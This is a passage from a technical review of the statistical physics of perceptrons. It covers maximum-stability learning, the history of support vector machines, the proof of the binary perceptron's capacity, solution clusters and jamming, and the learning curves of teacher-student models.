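In general, maximising the stability is equivalent to finding the shortest $w$ for which $w\cdot\eta^\mu\ge1$ for every pattern, and the stability is then $1/|w|$. One can picture each condition as a flat wall in weight space, and $w$ as a point that a spring pulls towards the origin. The point comes to rest against some of the walls, and their pushes balance the spring. Each wall can push only outwards at right angles to its surface, which means along $+\eta^\mu$. So $w$ is a sum of the $\eta^\mu$ with non-negative coefficients, and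 walls that the point does not touch contribute nothing.

The patterns with positive coefficients are now called support vectors. The two-input perceptron of the first section, which should output +1 only when both inputs are +1, has three of them, A, B and C. Multiplying each by its label and adding the results gives the perceptron's final weights, $(1,1,-1)$. The fourth pattern, D, lies three times as far from the hyperplane as the others, and removing it would not change the best weights.

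Whether a pattern is a support vector depends on the other patterns as well as its own position. Removing one support vector can turn another pattern into one, so an algorithm has to use the whole set of patterns to find the support vectors.

### The AdaTron

MinOver can only increase embedding strengths, so it never removes an early contribution that turns out to be unnecessary. Anlauf and Biehl's AdaTron can also decrease them. It goes through the patterns in turn and changes the strength of each to

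$$x_\mu\;\rightarrow\;\max\big\{0,\;x_\mu+\gamma\,(1-w\cdot\eta^\mu)\big\},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. A pattern whose product is below 1 gains strength in proportion to the shortfall. A pattern whose product is above 1 loses strength, but never goes below zero.

For the three vectors of the example, with $\gamma=1$ and $N$ replaced by their squared length of 25, the strength of $\eta^1$ is 1 after the first pass, 0.30 after the second and exactly zero after the third. The other two strengths then approach 2.5, and each pass reduces the remaining distance by 64 per cent. After six passes the stability is 2.22.

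The rule works because each step climbs a single hill. If the inputs have squared length $N$ and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 2, every change of strength increases the function

$$f(x)=\sum_\mu x_\mu-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{\mu,\nu}x_\mu x_\nu\,\eta^\mu\cdot\eta^\nu.$$

Every local maximum of this function is a global maximum, where the weights have maximum stability. If no weights classify all the patterns correctly, the function has no upper bound and some strengths grow without limit.

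### Comparison with Gardner's curve

For random patterns and large $N$, one can calculate how the older rules compare with the best weights:

| Load | Patterns the Hebb rule misclassifies | Stability of the pseudo-inverse rule | Maximum stability | Patterns at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 21% | no solution | 0.19 | 57% |

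The last column follows from the cavity argument, in which every pattern that would otherwise fall below the required stability ends up exactly at it. At low loads nearly all patterns are at the margin, so the pseudo-inverse rule, which puts all of them there, achieves almost the maximum stability.

Krauth and Mézard ran MinOver with $c=10$ on about a hundred sets of random patterns for each size of perceptron. They used the upper and lower limits from each run to estimate the true maximum, then extrapolated to infinite $N$. The estimates agreed with Gardner's replica calculation within their error bars.

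Both algorithms become slow near capacity, where $\kappa_{\max}$ shrinks in proportion to $2-\alpha$. The limit on the number of corrections in MinOver therefore grows as $(2-\alpha)^{-2}$, the same power that Opper found for the average learning time. Imhoff (1995) avoided this slowdown in *A polynomial training algorithm for calculating perceptrons of optimal stability*. His algorithm raises the products of all the worst patterns together until another pattern becomes equally bad, adds it to the group and continues. It needs at most on the order of $N^4$ arithmetic operations, even at capacity. Imhoff had no complete proof that it always works, but it reproduced Gardner's curve for perceptrons with 100 weights. For strongly biased patterns the results fell slightly below the curve, which he attributed to the small size of the perceptrons. Above capacity the algorithm still finds weights,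 but their stability is negative, and it may stop at one of many local optima.

### The generalized portrait

Researchers in Moscow had solved nearly the same problem more than twenty years earlier. In 1963 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexander Lerner proposed representing a class of objects by a "generalized portrait", a vector whose scalar product with every member of the class exceeds a threshold. In *On a Class of Perceptrons* (1964), Vapnik and Chervonenkis then looked for the unit vector whose smallest product with the members of one class is as large as possible, while its products with members of the other class stay below that value. This becomes Krauth and Mézard's problem if one multiplies each pattern by its label, puts all the resulting patterns in the first class and leaves the second empty.

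Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the best vector is unique and is a combination of "extreme vectors", which lie exactly at the threshold. They also designed a circuit to find the coefficients. Much as the AdaTron does, it drives each coefficient by the difference between 1 and the corresponding product and prevents the coefficient from changing sign. Its only inputs are the scalar products between pairs of patterns.

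The physicists wanted a large margin so that a memory would tolerate damage, whereas Vapnik and Chervonenkis wanted one so that new objects would be classified correctly. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015) dates the decisive step to June 1966, when Chervonenkis realised that leaving out a pattern that is not a support vector does not change the portrait, which therefore still classifies that pattern correctly. After training on $l$ examples, the expected error on a new one is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors among $l+1$ examples, divided by $l+1$. Vapnik thought the result too simple to publish, and it first appeared in their 1974 book. For random labels, which nobody can predict, the bound is at least one half, because at least half of the patterns are at the margin.

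Krauth and Mézard did not cite any of this work. Language alone does not explain why, because the Soviet journal also appeared in English. Personal contact was harder. According to the pattern recognition website 37steps, Soviet scientists rarely got permission to travel, so Lerner could not present a paper at a workshop that published it in 1972.

### What reached Bell Laboratories

A support vector machine separates two classes with a maximum-margin hyperplane, but in a space of features calculated from the inputs, such as the products of pairs of inputs. It never has to calculate the features themselves. Since the weights are a combination of support vectors, the output depends only on scalar products, and one can replace these with a function $K$, called a kernel:

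$$\hat y=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_\mu x_\mu\,y^\mu K(\xi^\mu,\xi)+b\Big),\qquad\text{for example}\quad K(\xi,\xi')=(\xi\cdot\xi'+1)^2,$$

where $b$ is a threshold. This kernel includes all products of two inputs, so the machine can learn XOR. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 32,896 such products, counting squares, but the kernel takes only one scalar product and a square.

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik introduced this combination in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (1992). Their classifier with a fourth-order kernel made slightly fewer errors on handwritten digits from real mail than a five-layer neural network designed for the task. They cited Krauth and Mézard in their introduction for maximising the margin, but based their algorithm on the generalized portrait, took the term "supporting patterns" from Vapnik, and found the weights with a standard optimisation routine instead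 of MinOver. The kernels came from the potential functions of Mark Aizerman, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer, who worked in Moscow in the 1960s.

Guyon knew the physicists' work before she joined Bell Laboratories. In *Data Mining History* (Guyon, 2016), she recalls that she was a doctoral student in Paris, comparing neural networks with kernel methods, when Krauth and Mézard published MinOver. She says MinOver inspired her first margin algorithm at Bell Laboratories, which enlarged the margins of multilayer networks. Vapnik, who shared her office, was promoting his own algorithm from the 1960s, and the two had heated discussions. Guyon's husband, Bernhard Boser, implemented Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. Vapnik suggested adding products of features, and Guyon proposed using kernels instead. Vapnik resisted at first because the inventors of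 the kernels had belonged to a competing team at his institute.

Guyon wrote this some 25 years later and misdates MinOver to 1989, but the citation from 1992 supports her main point, that the physicists' algorithm drew her attention to margins. The algorithm that became the support vector machine came from Vapnik, and its theory did not draw on spin glasses. In another early paper, Guyon, Boser and Vapnik call their maximum-margin method "the Generalized Portrait". Léon Bottou, a colleague at Bell Laboratories, divides the invention into three steps in *Support Vector Machine Software*: the optimal hyperplane of the 1960s, the kernels of 1991 and the "soft margin" of 1994, which tolerates some errors. Vapnik took part in all three. Loureiro's lecture slides make the connection to physics look closer than it was, because Loureiro quotes Guyon on MinOver and on the creation of support vector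 machines but leaves out her account of Vapnik's algorithm.

Since Vapnik was already promoting his method in the same office, the support vector machine might well have appeared without the physicists. They did influence Guyon, but how much difference this made is hard to say. She had also influenced them, since Krauth and Mézard discussed the pseudo-inverse rule she had helped develop.

Physics contributed more directly to support vector machines once they existed. By 1999 researchers were training them with a kernel version of the AdaTron. Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*, recognised support vector training as the optimal-stability problem that physicists had already studied, and extended the replica calculation to kernels. For polynomials of degree $z$ they found a capacity of $2N^z/z!$ random patterns, again two per coefficient, as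 Cover's count requires. When the labels followed a linear rule instead, a machine with a quadratic kernel learned the rule from a number of examples proportional to $N$, although the machine had about $N^2/2$ coefficients. The share of examples that were support vectors fell towards zero as the load increased.

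## Binary weights and the failure of replica symmetry

Replica symmetry was a safe assumption for Gardner's perceptron because its weights are continuous. When every weight must be +1 or −1, the assumption gives an impossible storage capacity. Krauth and Mézard found the correct value, about 0.833 patterns per weight, in 1989, and mathematicians completed the proof in 2026.

Krauth and Mézard had two reasons to study binary weights. First, no practical device can store a weight with infinite precision, and one bit per weight is the extreme case of limited precision. Second, $N$ binary weights hold exactly $N$ bits, which makes it easy to compare the information the perceptron stores with the size of its memory.

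### Solutions at the corners of a cube

The possible weight vectors of a binary perceptron are the $2^N$ corners of a cube. Suppose a perceptron with three weights has to classify two patterns which, multiplied by their labels, are $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,-1)$. Of the eight corners, only $(1,1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$ classify both correctly. Any path between them that changes one weight at a time passes through a corner that misclassifies a pattern. If the weights can be real numbers, they can move along the straight line between the two corners, where every point is also a solution.

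The convexity that protected replica symmetry is therefore gone. Gardner and Derrida nevertheless tried the replica-symmetric calculation for binary weights in 1988. The number of solutions, $\mathcal N$, takes the place of the Gardner volume, and its logarithm per weight is the entropy. For $\kappa=0$ the formula is

$$\frac1N\langle\ln\mathcal N\rangle=\int Dt\,\ln\big(2\cosh(\sqrt r\,t)\big)-\frac{r(1-q)}{2}+\alpha\int Dt\,\ln H\left(\frac{\sqrt q\,t}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right),$$

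where $q$ is the overlap between two typical solutions and $r$ measures how strongly the patterns push each weight towards one sign. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$q=\int Dt\,\tanh^2(\sqrt r\,t),\qquad r=\frac{\alpha}{1-q}\int Dt\left[\frac{G(u)}{H(u)}\right]^2,\qquad u=\frac{\sqrt q\,t}{\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

For spherical weights, the capacity was the load at which $q$ reaches 1. For binary weights, as $q$ approaches 1, $r(1-q)^2$ approaches $2/\pi$ by the first equation and $\alpha/2$ by the second, so the same criterion gives $\alpha=4/\pi$, or about 1.27. With spherical weights, the first limit is 1 instead of $2/\pi$ and the second is unchanged, which gives the familiar capacity of 2.

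A simple count shows that the replica-symmetric capacity of 1.27 cannot be right. Given $P$ inputs, each of the $2^N$ weight vectors produces one labelling, so together they produce at most $2^N$ of the $2^P$ possible labellings. With ten more patterns than weights, they can produce at most one in every 1,024 labellings. The capacity is therefore at most 1 for any set of inputs and any learning rule.

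### Where the entropy reaches zero

Krauth and Mézard compared four loads at which something happens in the calculation:

| Load | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.833 | The replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero |
| 1 | The average number of solutions falls below one |
| 1.015 | The replica-symmetric solution becomes unstable to small changes |
| 1.273 | The overlap $q$ reaches 1 |

The first value, 0.833, is the capacity, because at higher loads the entropy is negative, which would mean fewer than one solution. Weights on a sphere have no such limit, since a volume can be arbitrarily small, and the region of solutions shrinks to a point before it vanishes. Binary weight vectors are the corners of a cube, and no corner is a solution beyond the capacity, even though the solutions have not yet drawn close together. At a load of 0.833 the overlap is only 0.56, so two typical solutions still differ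 in about 22 per cent of their weights.

Krauth and Mézard also gave a rough geometric argument. Gardner's formula gives the fraction of the sphere that solves the task. If the position of this region is independent of the cube's corners, it should contain about one of the $2^N$ corners when the fraction is $2^{-N}$, which happens at a load of 0.85. At that load, the typical overlap $q$ between real-valued solutions is about 0.5. The argument isn't exact, because the shape of the region isn't completely random, but it shows that binary solutions should disappear long before $q$ reaches 1.

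Krauth and Mézard still needed a consistent theory above 0.833. The usual test for replica symmetry did not reveal a problem there, because it detects only small departures from the symmetric solution. They therefore looked for a very different solution, using one step of Parisi's scheme for replica symmetry breaking. They took the number of errors as the energy, as Gardner and Derrida had, and divided the $n$ replicas into groups of $m$. Replicas have overlap $q_1$ if they are in the same group and a smaller overlap $q_0$ if they are in different groups. In Parisi's interpretation, the weight vectors form separate clusters, with overlap $q_1$ within a cluster and $q_0$ between clusters, and $1-m$ is the probability that two randomly chosen vectors belong to the same cluster.

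The equations had a new solution only with $q_1=1$, so each cluster is in effect a single weight vector. The $m$ replicas in a group then coincide and count as one replica at the higher temperature $T/m$. The equation for $m$ sets the replica-symmetric entropy to zero at $T/m$, so $T/m$ is the freezing temperature $T_c$. Replica symmetry holds down to $T_c$. Below $T_c$, the perceptron is stuck in a few weight vectors and its energy stays constant. Derrida's random energy model freezes in the same way, although its energies are independent and the perceptron's are correlated.

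Below a load of 0.833 the entropy stays positive down to zero temperature, and the perceptron reaches zero errors without freezing. Above 0.833 it freezes while it still makes errors. The replica-symmetric formula therefore gives the right number of solutions up to capacity, and the mistake was to take $q=1$ as the sign that they had run out. Below capacity, a single overlap describes the solutions even though they lie far apart, because there are exponentially many of them. Two random solutions are almost never identical, and nearly all pairs have the same overlap.

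A second step of symmetry breaking changed nothing in the range that Krauth and Mézard could examine, and they concluded that their solution "might be exact". Early simulations could not determine whether it was. One estimate put the capacity between 0.6 and 0.9, and Gardner and Derrida had found $0.75\pm0.05$ in small systems. Krauth and Opper improved on these estimates by checking every possible weight vector for perceptrons with up to 25 weights, more than 33 million vectors at the largest size. They used Gaussian inputs to reduce the effects of small size, and extrapolated to a capacity of about 0.82. They also tested the theory far above capacity, at ten patterns per weight, where the best possible stability is negative. The theory gave a value of −1.508, and the simulations gave $-1.52\pm0.02$.

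### The proof of the capacity

Mathematicians took more than three decades to prove the value, mainly because the average number of solutions, $2^{N-P}$, is misleading. For a thousand weights and 833 patterns, this average is about $10^{50}$, although a typical set of patterns is close to having no solution. The solutions for any one set lean towards a common centre that depends on the patterns, and a few unusually easy sets dominate the average.

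Jeong Han Kim and James Roche (1998) and Talagrand (1999) showed that the capacity is strictly between 0 and 1. Even this small improvement on the counting bound of 1 was hard to prove. Later work by Changji Xu, and by Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun, showed that solutions disappear within a narrow range of loads, but did not rule out that this range moves as $N$ grows. In 2024 Dylan Altschuler and Konstantin Tikhomirov lowered the upper bound to 0.847.

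In *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (presented in 2019, published in full in 2025), Ding and Sun proved that the binary perceptron, also called the Ising perceptron, has solutions with positive probability at every load below Krauth and Mézard's value. Because the transition is narrow, this probability then tends to one. The standard way to prove that solutions exist is to show that the average of $\mathcal N^2$ is not much larger than the square of the average of $\mathcal N$. This fails when the average of $\mathcal N$ is far from its typical value. Ding and Sun therefore first estimated the centre of the solutions and then counted only solutions in a suitable position around it. Given the centre, the average of this count is close to its typical value.

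Their proof assumed that a certain function of one variable is negative except at two points, which they could not prove. This function measures how much pairs of solutions with a given overlap contribute to the average of $\mathcal N^2$. Brice Huang (2024), in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, proved the matching upper bound by fixing the centre in advance and showing that above the predicted capacity the expected number of solutions around it vanishes. His proof also assumed that a function of two variables is never positive on an infinite plane. Ordinary numerical calculations supported both assumptions but could not prove them because of rounding errors.

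Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, proved that the two equations for $q$ and $r$ have exactly one solution below a load of $4/\pi$ and none at or above it. The value that Gardner and Derrida found is therefore the load at which the equations stop having a solution, not the perceptron's capacity. More generally, for any required stability $\kappa\ge0$, this threshold is $2/\pi$ times Gardner's capacity. Ding and Sun had used a computer for one step of their uniqueness result, but Nakajima's proof requires no numerical checks. GPT-5 helped him develop the intermediate steps, though he had to correct gaps and errors in its answers.

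Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, completed the proof for $\kappa=0$ by verifying Ding and Sun's condition and Huang's condition. He used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. Huang's condition was harder to verify because no finite set of ranges covers an infinite plane, and the function approaches zero very slowly in some directions. Shmalo changed coordinates to turn the plane into a bounded convex region, and separately treated the point where the function equals zero. Some constants in an early version of Ding and Sun's paper failed the stricter check, so he replaced that part of the argument. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

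Mathematicians also wanted a formula for the perceptron at any load and temperature, including loads where it must make errors. Chen and Mourrat (2026), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, credit OpenAI with such formulas for both binary and spherical weights, in two preprints dated 24 September 2026. The preprints are part of a release of results that, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced. Chen and Mourrat explain both formulas in the same way. The free energy satisfies an equation whose starting condition has one part for the weights and one for the patterns. The part for the weights is convex whatever the penalty on errors, and they argue that this is enough for a Parisi-type formula. They prove it fully only for a restricted class of penalties.

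### Isolated solutions and dense clusters

Krauth and Mézard's analysis implied that typical solutions lie far apart, in clusters of negligible size. Haiping Huang, Michael Wong and Yoshiyuki Kabashima went further in 2013 and 2014 and predicted that a typical solution has no other solution within a distance proportional to $N$.

One can see why by fixing a weight vector with a million weights and drawing half a million patterns that it classifies correctly. Changing one weight turns the hyperplane by only 0.002 radians, so it alters the output for a given pattern with a probability of about 0.0006. But the chance that it alters none of the half a million outputs is about $10^{-138}$, and there are only a million such neighbours. In general, changing $k$ weights leaves all the outputs intact with a probability of roughly

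$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\alpha}{\pi}\sqrt{kN}\right).$$

The number of weight vectors at distance $k$ increases with $k$, but if $k$ is a small enough fraction of $N$, there are too few of them to include another solution.

This calculation fixes the solution first and then draws the patterns, which favours sets of patterns with unusually many solutions, so its result does not automatically apply to a random solution of typical patterns. Gong and Li (2026) avoided this problem in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* by making the number of patterns slightly random. The numbers of patterns that rule out different sets of weight vectors are then independent, and the total number of solutions no longer appears in the calculation. They proved that the predicted isolation occurs for every required stability, at every load where solutions exist.

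Surprisingly, algorithms can still find solutions. A search that changes a few weights at a time cannot move between isolated corners without making errors, and physicists generally expected a problem with such scattered solutions to be hard. Kim and Roche's algorithm provably succeeds below a load of 0.005, and in 2025 Shuangping Li, Tselil Schramm and Kangjie Zhou raised the proven range to 0.1. In practice, the best algorithms reach loads of about 0.75 to 0.77, according to Stojnic's *Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025). Several practical methods pass messages between patterns and weights, so that each weight gradually becomes biased toward +1 or −1.

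Carlo Baldassi and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2015. They looked for places in the cube with as many solutions nearby as possible, instead of looking around a typical solution. They found dense clusters containing exponentially many solutions. These solutions are an exponentially small share of the total, so a calculation of typical properties, such as Krauth and Mézard's, does not detect them. On this view, efficient algorithms succeed because they end up in the rare clusters and avoid the isolated solutions.

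The explanation requires that dense clusters exist and that efficient algorithms cannot find isolated solutions. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly proved the first at low loads for the symmetric binary perceptron, in which every weighted sum must lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second for stable algorithms, whose results hardly move after a tiny random change to the patterns. If such an algorithm reliably found an isolated solution, then after a tiny change it would have to end near the same place, and there would again have to be exactly one solution there. But the change may destroy the old solution or admit several new ones, so the number of solutions nearby cannot reliably be one.

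It follows that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with a probability of at most about 0.84. A stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one. This applies to Kim and Roche's algorithm, which is known to be stable, so there is now strong evidence for Baldassi's explanation at low loads. Gong and colleagues expect several newer algorithms to be stable too, but have not proved it. The argument doesn't show at what load efficient algorithms stop working.

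### Estimates of a computational threshold

Calculations of the number of solutions in the dense clusters suggest that the clusters break up at a load between 0.77 and 0.78, close to where practical algorithms fail. Stojnic obtained a similar figure with a different method, which produces a series of estimates, each with more adjustable parameters than the last. The second estimate is the capacity, 0.8331. From the third on, the parameters no longer follow the decreasing order that a physical solution would have, and the estimates fall, reaching 0.7764 at the fifth. He proposes that the limit of these estimates is the largest load at which efficient algorithms can work.

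*Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (Stojnic, 2026) tested the idea on the symmetric version, whose capacity is easy to calculate. Reversing all the weights of a solution gives another solution, so the solutions are always centred on zero and their average number is a good guide to the capacity. With $\kappa=1$, 68.3 per cent of the weight vectors satisfy any given pattern, and solving $2^N\times0.683^P=1$ gives a capacity $P/N$ of about 1.816.

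| | Binary perceptron, $\kappa=0$ | Symmetric version, $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.833 | 1.816 |
| Dense clusters break up | 0.77–0.78 | about 1.58 |
| Stojnic's estimate of the computational threshold | 0.776 | 1.59–1.60 |

Stojnic also designed an algorithm for the symmetric version that comes close to his estimate in practice. The last two rows agree strikingly well for two methods that have little in common, but this is only numerical evidence. Nobody has proved that efficient algorithms fail above these loads, or explained why a change in the order of Stojnic's parameters should limit what a computer can do. A better algorithm could still move the practical limit closer to capacity.

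### Negative stability and jammed spheres

With spherical weights, the solution space also stops being convex if the required stability $\kappa$ is negative, which allows a pattern to lie on the wrong side of the hyperplane by up to $|\kappa|$. Each pattern then rules out a cap smaller than half the sphere. The solutions form the region left after removing $P$ such caps, which can have holes or split into separate pieces.

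The weight vector behaves like a particle moving among fixed obstacles. As the load rises, the space available to the particle shrinks until it can no longer move. Physicists call this jamming, and it also occurs when hard spheres are packed so tightly that they lock together. A pattern exactly at the required stability corresponds to a contact between two spheres.

Each pattern exactly at the margin, called a contact, gives an equation for the weights. $N$ weights cannot satisfy more than $N$ random equations at once, so replica symmetry fails where it predicts more than $N$ contacts. In Gardner's theory, the number of contacts at capacity is $N\alpha_c(\kappa)\,\Phi(\kappa)$. This is $0.44N$ for $\kappa=1$, $0.66N$ for $\kappa=0.5$ and exactly $N$ for $\kappa=0$. For $\kappa=-0.5$, the theory gives a capacity of 4.77 and $1.47N$ contacts, which exceeds the limit.

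One step of symmetry breaking is not enough to correct this. The overlaps take a continuous range of values, with clusters inside clusters, as Györgyi and Reimann proposed for perceptrons above capacity. The number of contacts at jamming then equals the number of weights, a condition that physicists call isostatic. Near jamming, the small gaps between the particle and its obstacles and the weak forces at the contacts both follow power laws, with the same exponents as for hard spheres in a space of very many dimensions. With positive stability there are fewer contacts and no such power laws. A related problem in linear programming also lacks the power laws, even though it has as many contacts as variables, so the power laws seem to depend on the fragmentation of the solution space as well as on the number of contacts. Physicists suspect that many non-convex problems with continuous variables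 share these exponents, which would make the perceptron a model system for jamming, as the Ising model is for magnets.

Earlier estimates of the capacity at negative stability were approximate because they assumed replica symmetry or one step of breaking. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* gives the exact value from the solution with continuous symmetry breaking. It also reports an overlap gap in part of the range, meaning that pairs of typical solutions never have certain intermediate overlaps. Theorems which guarantee that message-passing algorithms reach capacity do not apply there. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the errors fastest, falls short of capacity with or without a gap. The point beyond which it must fail is less clear than for binary weights, because the method that locates the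 break-up of dense clusters gives a threshold here that simple algorithms easily exceed. In October 2026, P. M. Aronow and Patrick Lopatto published a rigorous treatment of the physics of this case, covering its capacity, isostatic jamming and continuous symmetry breaking.

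## Learning a rule from a teacher

A perceptron that has stored random labels does no better than chance on a new pattern, because nothing connects the labels to the inputs. To study learning, physicists needed labels that follow a rule, and around 1989 they began using a second perceptron with fixed weights, the teacher, to generate them. The student perceptron is trained on the inputs and the teacher's labels, without access to the teacher's weights. Its generalisation error $\varepsilon$ is the probability that it labels a new random input differently from the teacher. The learning curve is $\varepsilon$ as a function of the load $\alpha$, which is now the number of examples per weight. This problem has no storage capacity, because the teacher's own weights fit any number of examples.

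Gardner and Derrida (1989) took an early step in this direction with binary weights in *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*. In the same year Vallet calculated the learning curve of the Hebb rule, and in 1990 Györgyi and Tishby published a theory for students with continuous weights. They could use Gardner's calculation with little change. Urbanczik (2002) shows in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* that the teacher joins the $n$ replicas as one more weight vector. This adds a single order parameter, the overlap $R=\frac1N\sum_i w_i w^T_i$ between student and teacher.

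### From an angle to an error

The overlap alone determines the generalisation error. If both weight vectors have squared length $N$, then $R=\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Only the part of an input that lies in the plane of the two vectors affects either output, and for a random input this part is equally likely to point in any direction. The student's and the teacher's hyperplanes cross this plane in two lines, also at an angle $\theta$. Student and teacher disagree when the input falls into one of the two opposite wedges between the lines. Together the wedges take up $2\theta$ of the full $2\pi$, so

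$$\varepsilon=\frac{\theta}{\pi}=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R.$$

Lucibello and Malatesta point out that the same argument works for binary weights. When $R=0$, the student does no better than chance, so $\varepsilon=\frac12$. The error is 14 per cent at an overlap of 0.9 and still 4.5 per cent at 0.99, because for small angles it is proportional to the square root of $1-R$.

### The Hebb rule in full

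The Hebb rule adds up all the inputs, each multiplied by its label:

$$w=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}y^\mu\xi^\mu.$$

To find the angle between $w$ and the teacher, one can split each term into a part along the teacher's direction and a part perpendicular to it. The input's component along the teacher's direction, $t$, is a Gaussian variable of variance 1. The label is the sign of $t$, so each term contributes $|t|$ in this direction, which is always positive and averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. After $P$ examples these contributions add up to about $P\sqrt{2/\pi}$.

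The label has nothing to do with the other $N-1$ components, so these add up like the steps of a random walk. Each term has a squared length of about $N$ in these directions, and after $P$ examples the total length is about $\sqrt{PN}$. The ratio of the two lengths is the tangent of the angle:

$$\tan\theta=\frac{\sqrt{PN}}{P\sqrt{2/\pi}}=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\alpha}},\qquad R=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi/(2\alpha)}}.$$

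With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, the student's vector extends about 800 units along the teacher and 1,000 units at right angles to it. The angle is 51 degrees and the error 0.29. For large loads the angle is small and

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\alpha}}\approx\frac{0.40}{\sqrt\alpha}.$$

A Hebb student therefore needs four times as many examples to halve its error. The Hebb rule also includes no check that the student classifies its training examples correctly, and at a load of 1 the student misclassifies about 7 per cent of them.

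### A student drawn at random

Gardner's approach suggests a different student, which physicists call a Gibbs student. It is drawn at random from all the weight vectors that fit the examples. Finding its error requires knowing the region these vectors occupy, which differs from the region Gardner studied.

Weigt and Engel (1996), in *Multifractality and percolation in the coupling space of perceptrons*, explain the difference by the sizes of the cells, which are the regions that Cover counted, one for each separable labelling. Random labels are equally likely to correspond to any cell, whatever its size, but a random teacher is more likely to lie in a large one. For example, if a perceptron has two weights and the two patterns are 60 degrees apart, the lines perpendicular to them cut the circle of weight vectors into two arcs of 60 degrees and two of 120. Random labels correspond to a wide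 arc half the time, whereas a random teacher lies in a wide arc two thirds of the time.

In a perceptron with 100 weights and 100 examples, the solutions typically fill about $10^{-26}$ of the weight space if a teacher provides the labels, compared with $10^{-37}$ if the labels are random. In the replica calculation, the number of replicas goes to 0 for storage and to 1 for learning from a teacher. Weigt and Engel credit Derrida with observing that the sizes of the cells determine both storage and learning from a teacher.

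If the teacher is itself a random point on the sphere, the calculation becomes simpler. After the student has seen the examples, the teacher is equally likely to be anywhere in the region of consistent weights. Student and teacher are then two random points of the same region, so their overlap $R$ equals the overlap $q$ between two students. Physicists know this as the Nishimori condition. It holds whenever the student knows everything about how the data arose except the teacher's weights. It also protects replica symmetry, and mathematicians have since proved the replica results for this case, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural networks*. For continuous weights the overlap satisfies

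$$\frac{R}{1-R}=\frac{\alpha}{\pi\sqrt{1-R^2}}\int\frac{Dz}{H\left(\sqrt{\frac{R}{1+R}}\;z\right)}.$$

As $R$ approaches 1 the integral approaches 3.20, and the equation gives $\varepsilon\approx2/(3.20\,\alpha)$, or $0.625/\alpha$.

A rough argument explains why this error falls as $1/\alpha$ and not as $1/\sqrt\alpha$. A new example removes a sizeable part of the region only if its plane passes through the region, and the probability of this is proportional to $\varepsilon$. In $N$ dimensions, a region of width $\varepsilon$ has a volume of order $\varepsilon^N$, so each example lowers $N\ln\varepsilon$ by an average of $c\,\varepsilon$, where $c$ is a constant. Hence

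$$\frac{d\ln\varepsilon}{d\alpha}=-c\,\varepsilon,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\varepsilon\approx\frac{1}{c\,\alpha}.$$

Urbanczik notes that even the worst of the consistent students improves as $1/\alpha$, with a larger constant.

### Why a vote does better than its members

One can let all the consistent students vote on each new input instead of choosing one of them. If a fraction $p$ of them answer +1, the correct answer is +1 with probability $p$, since the teacher is equally likely to be any of them. The majority is therefore wrong with a probability equal to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. A single random student is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$, the chance that it and the teacher give different answers. If nine tenths of the students agree, the vote errs 10 per cent of the time and a random student 18 per cent. The vote's error is never larger than the random student's and never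 less than half of it. No method can do better than the vote with the same information, so it is called the Bayes-optimal algorithm. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues compared the learning curves of these two algorithms for general classes of rules, not just perceptrons.

For a large perceptron one can calculate the advantage exactly. As in Mézard's cavity calculation, the students' weighted sums for a new input follow a bell curve around the sum that the average weight vector gives. The majority therefore always agrees with a single perceptron at the centre of the region. This average vector has an overlap of $R$ with the teacher and a squared length of $RN$. Stretching it to full length raises the overlap to $\sqrt R$, so

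$$\varepsilon_{\text{vote}}=\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt R.$$

At large loads the centre's angle to the teacher is smaller than the random student's by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the error is about $0.442/\alpha$. Student and teacher lie at the same distance from the centre in unrelated directions, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so by Pythagoras' theorem they are $\sqrt2$ times as far from each other as from the centre. Opper and Haussler (1991), in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm*, found that the ratio also approaches $\sqrt2$ for noisy examples, under certain assumptions. They also showed that a network with a layer of hidden units can approximate the vote.

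The student of maximum stability comes close to this optimum because it lies as far as possible from the walls of the region, and so near the centre. Its error is about $0.50/\alpha$ at large loads. With a teacher, the maximum stability stays positive at every load and shrinks roughly as $1/\alpha$. Because the number of support vectors approaches $N$, Chervonenkis's leave-one-out argument bounds the error by about $N/P=1/\alpha$, twice the true value.

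Solving the equations for the four students gives these errors:

| Load | Hebb rule | Random consistent student | Maximum stability | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 34% | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 23% | 24% | 19% | 17% |
| 5 | 16% | 12% | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 12% | 6.2% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
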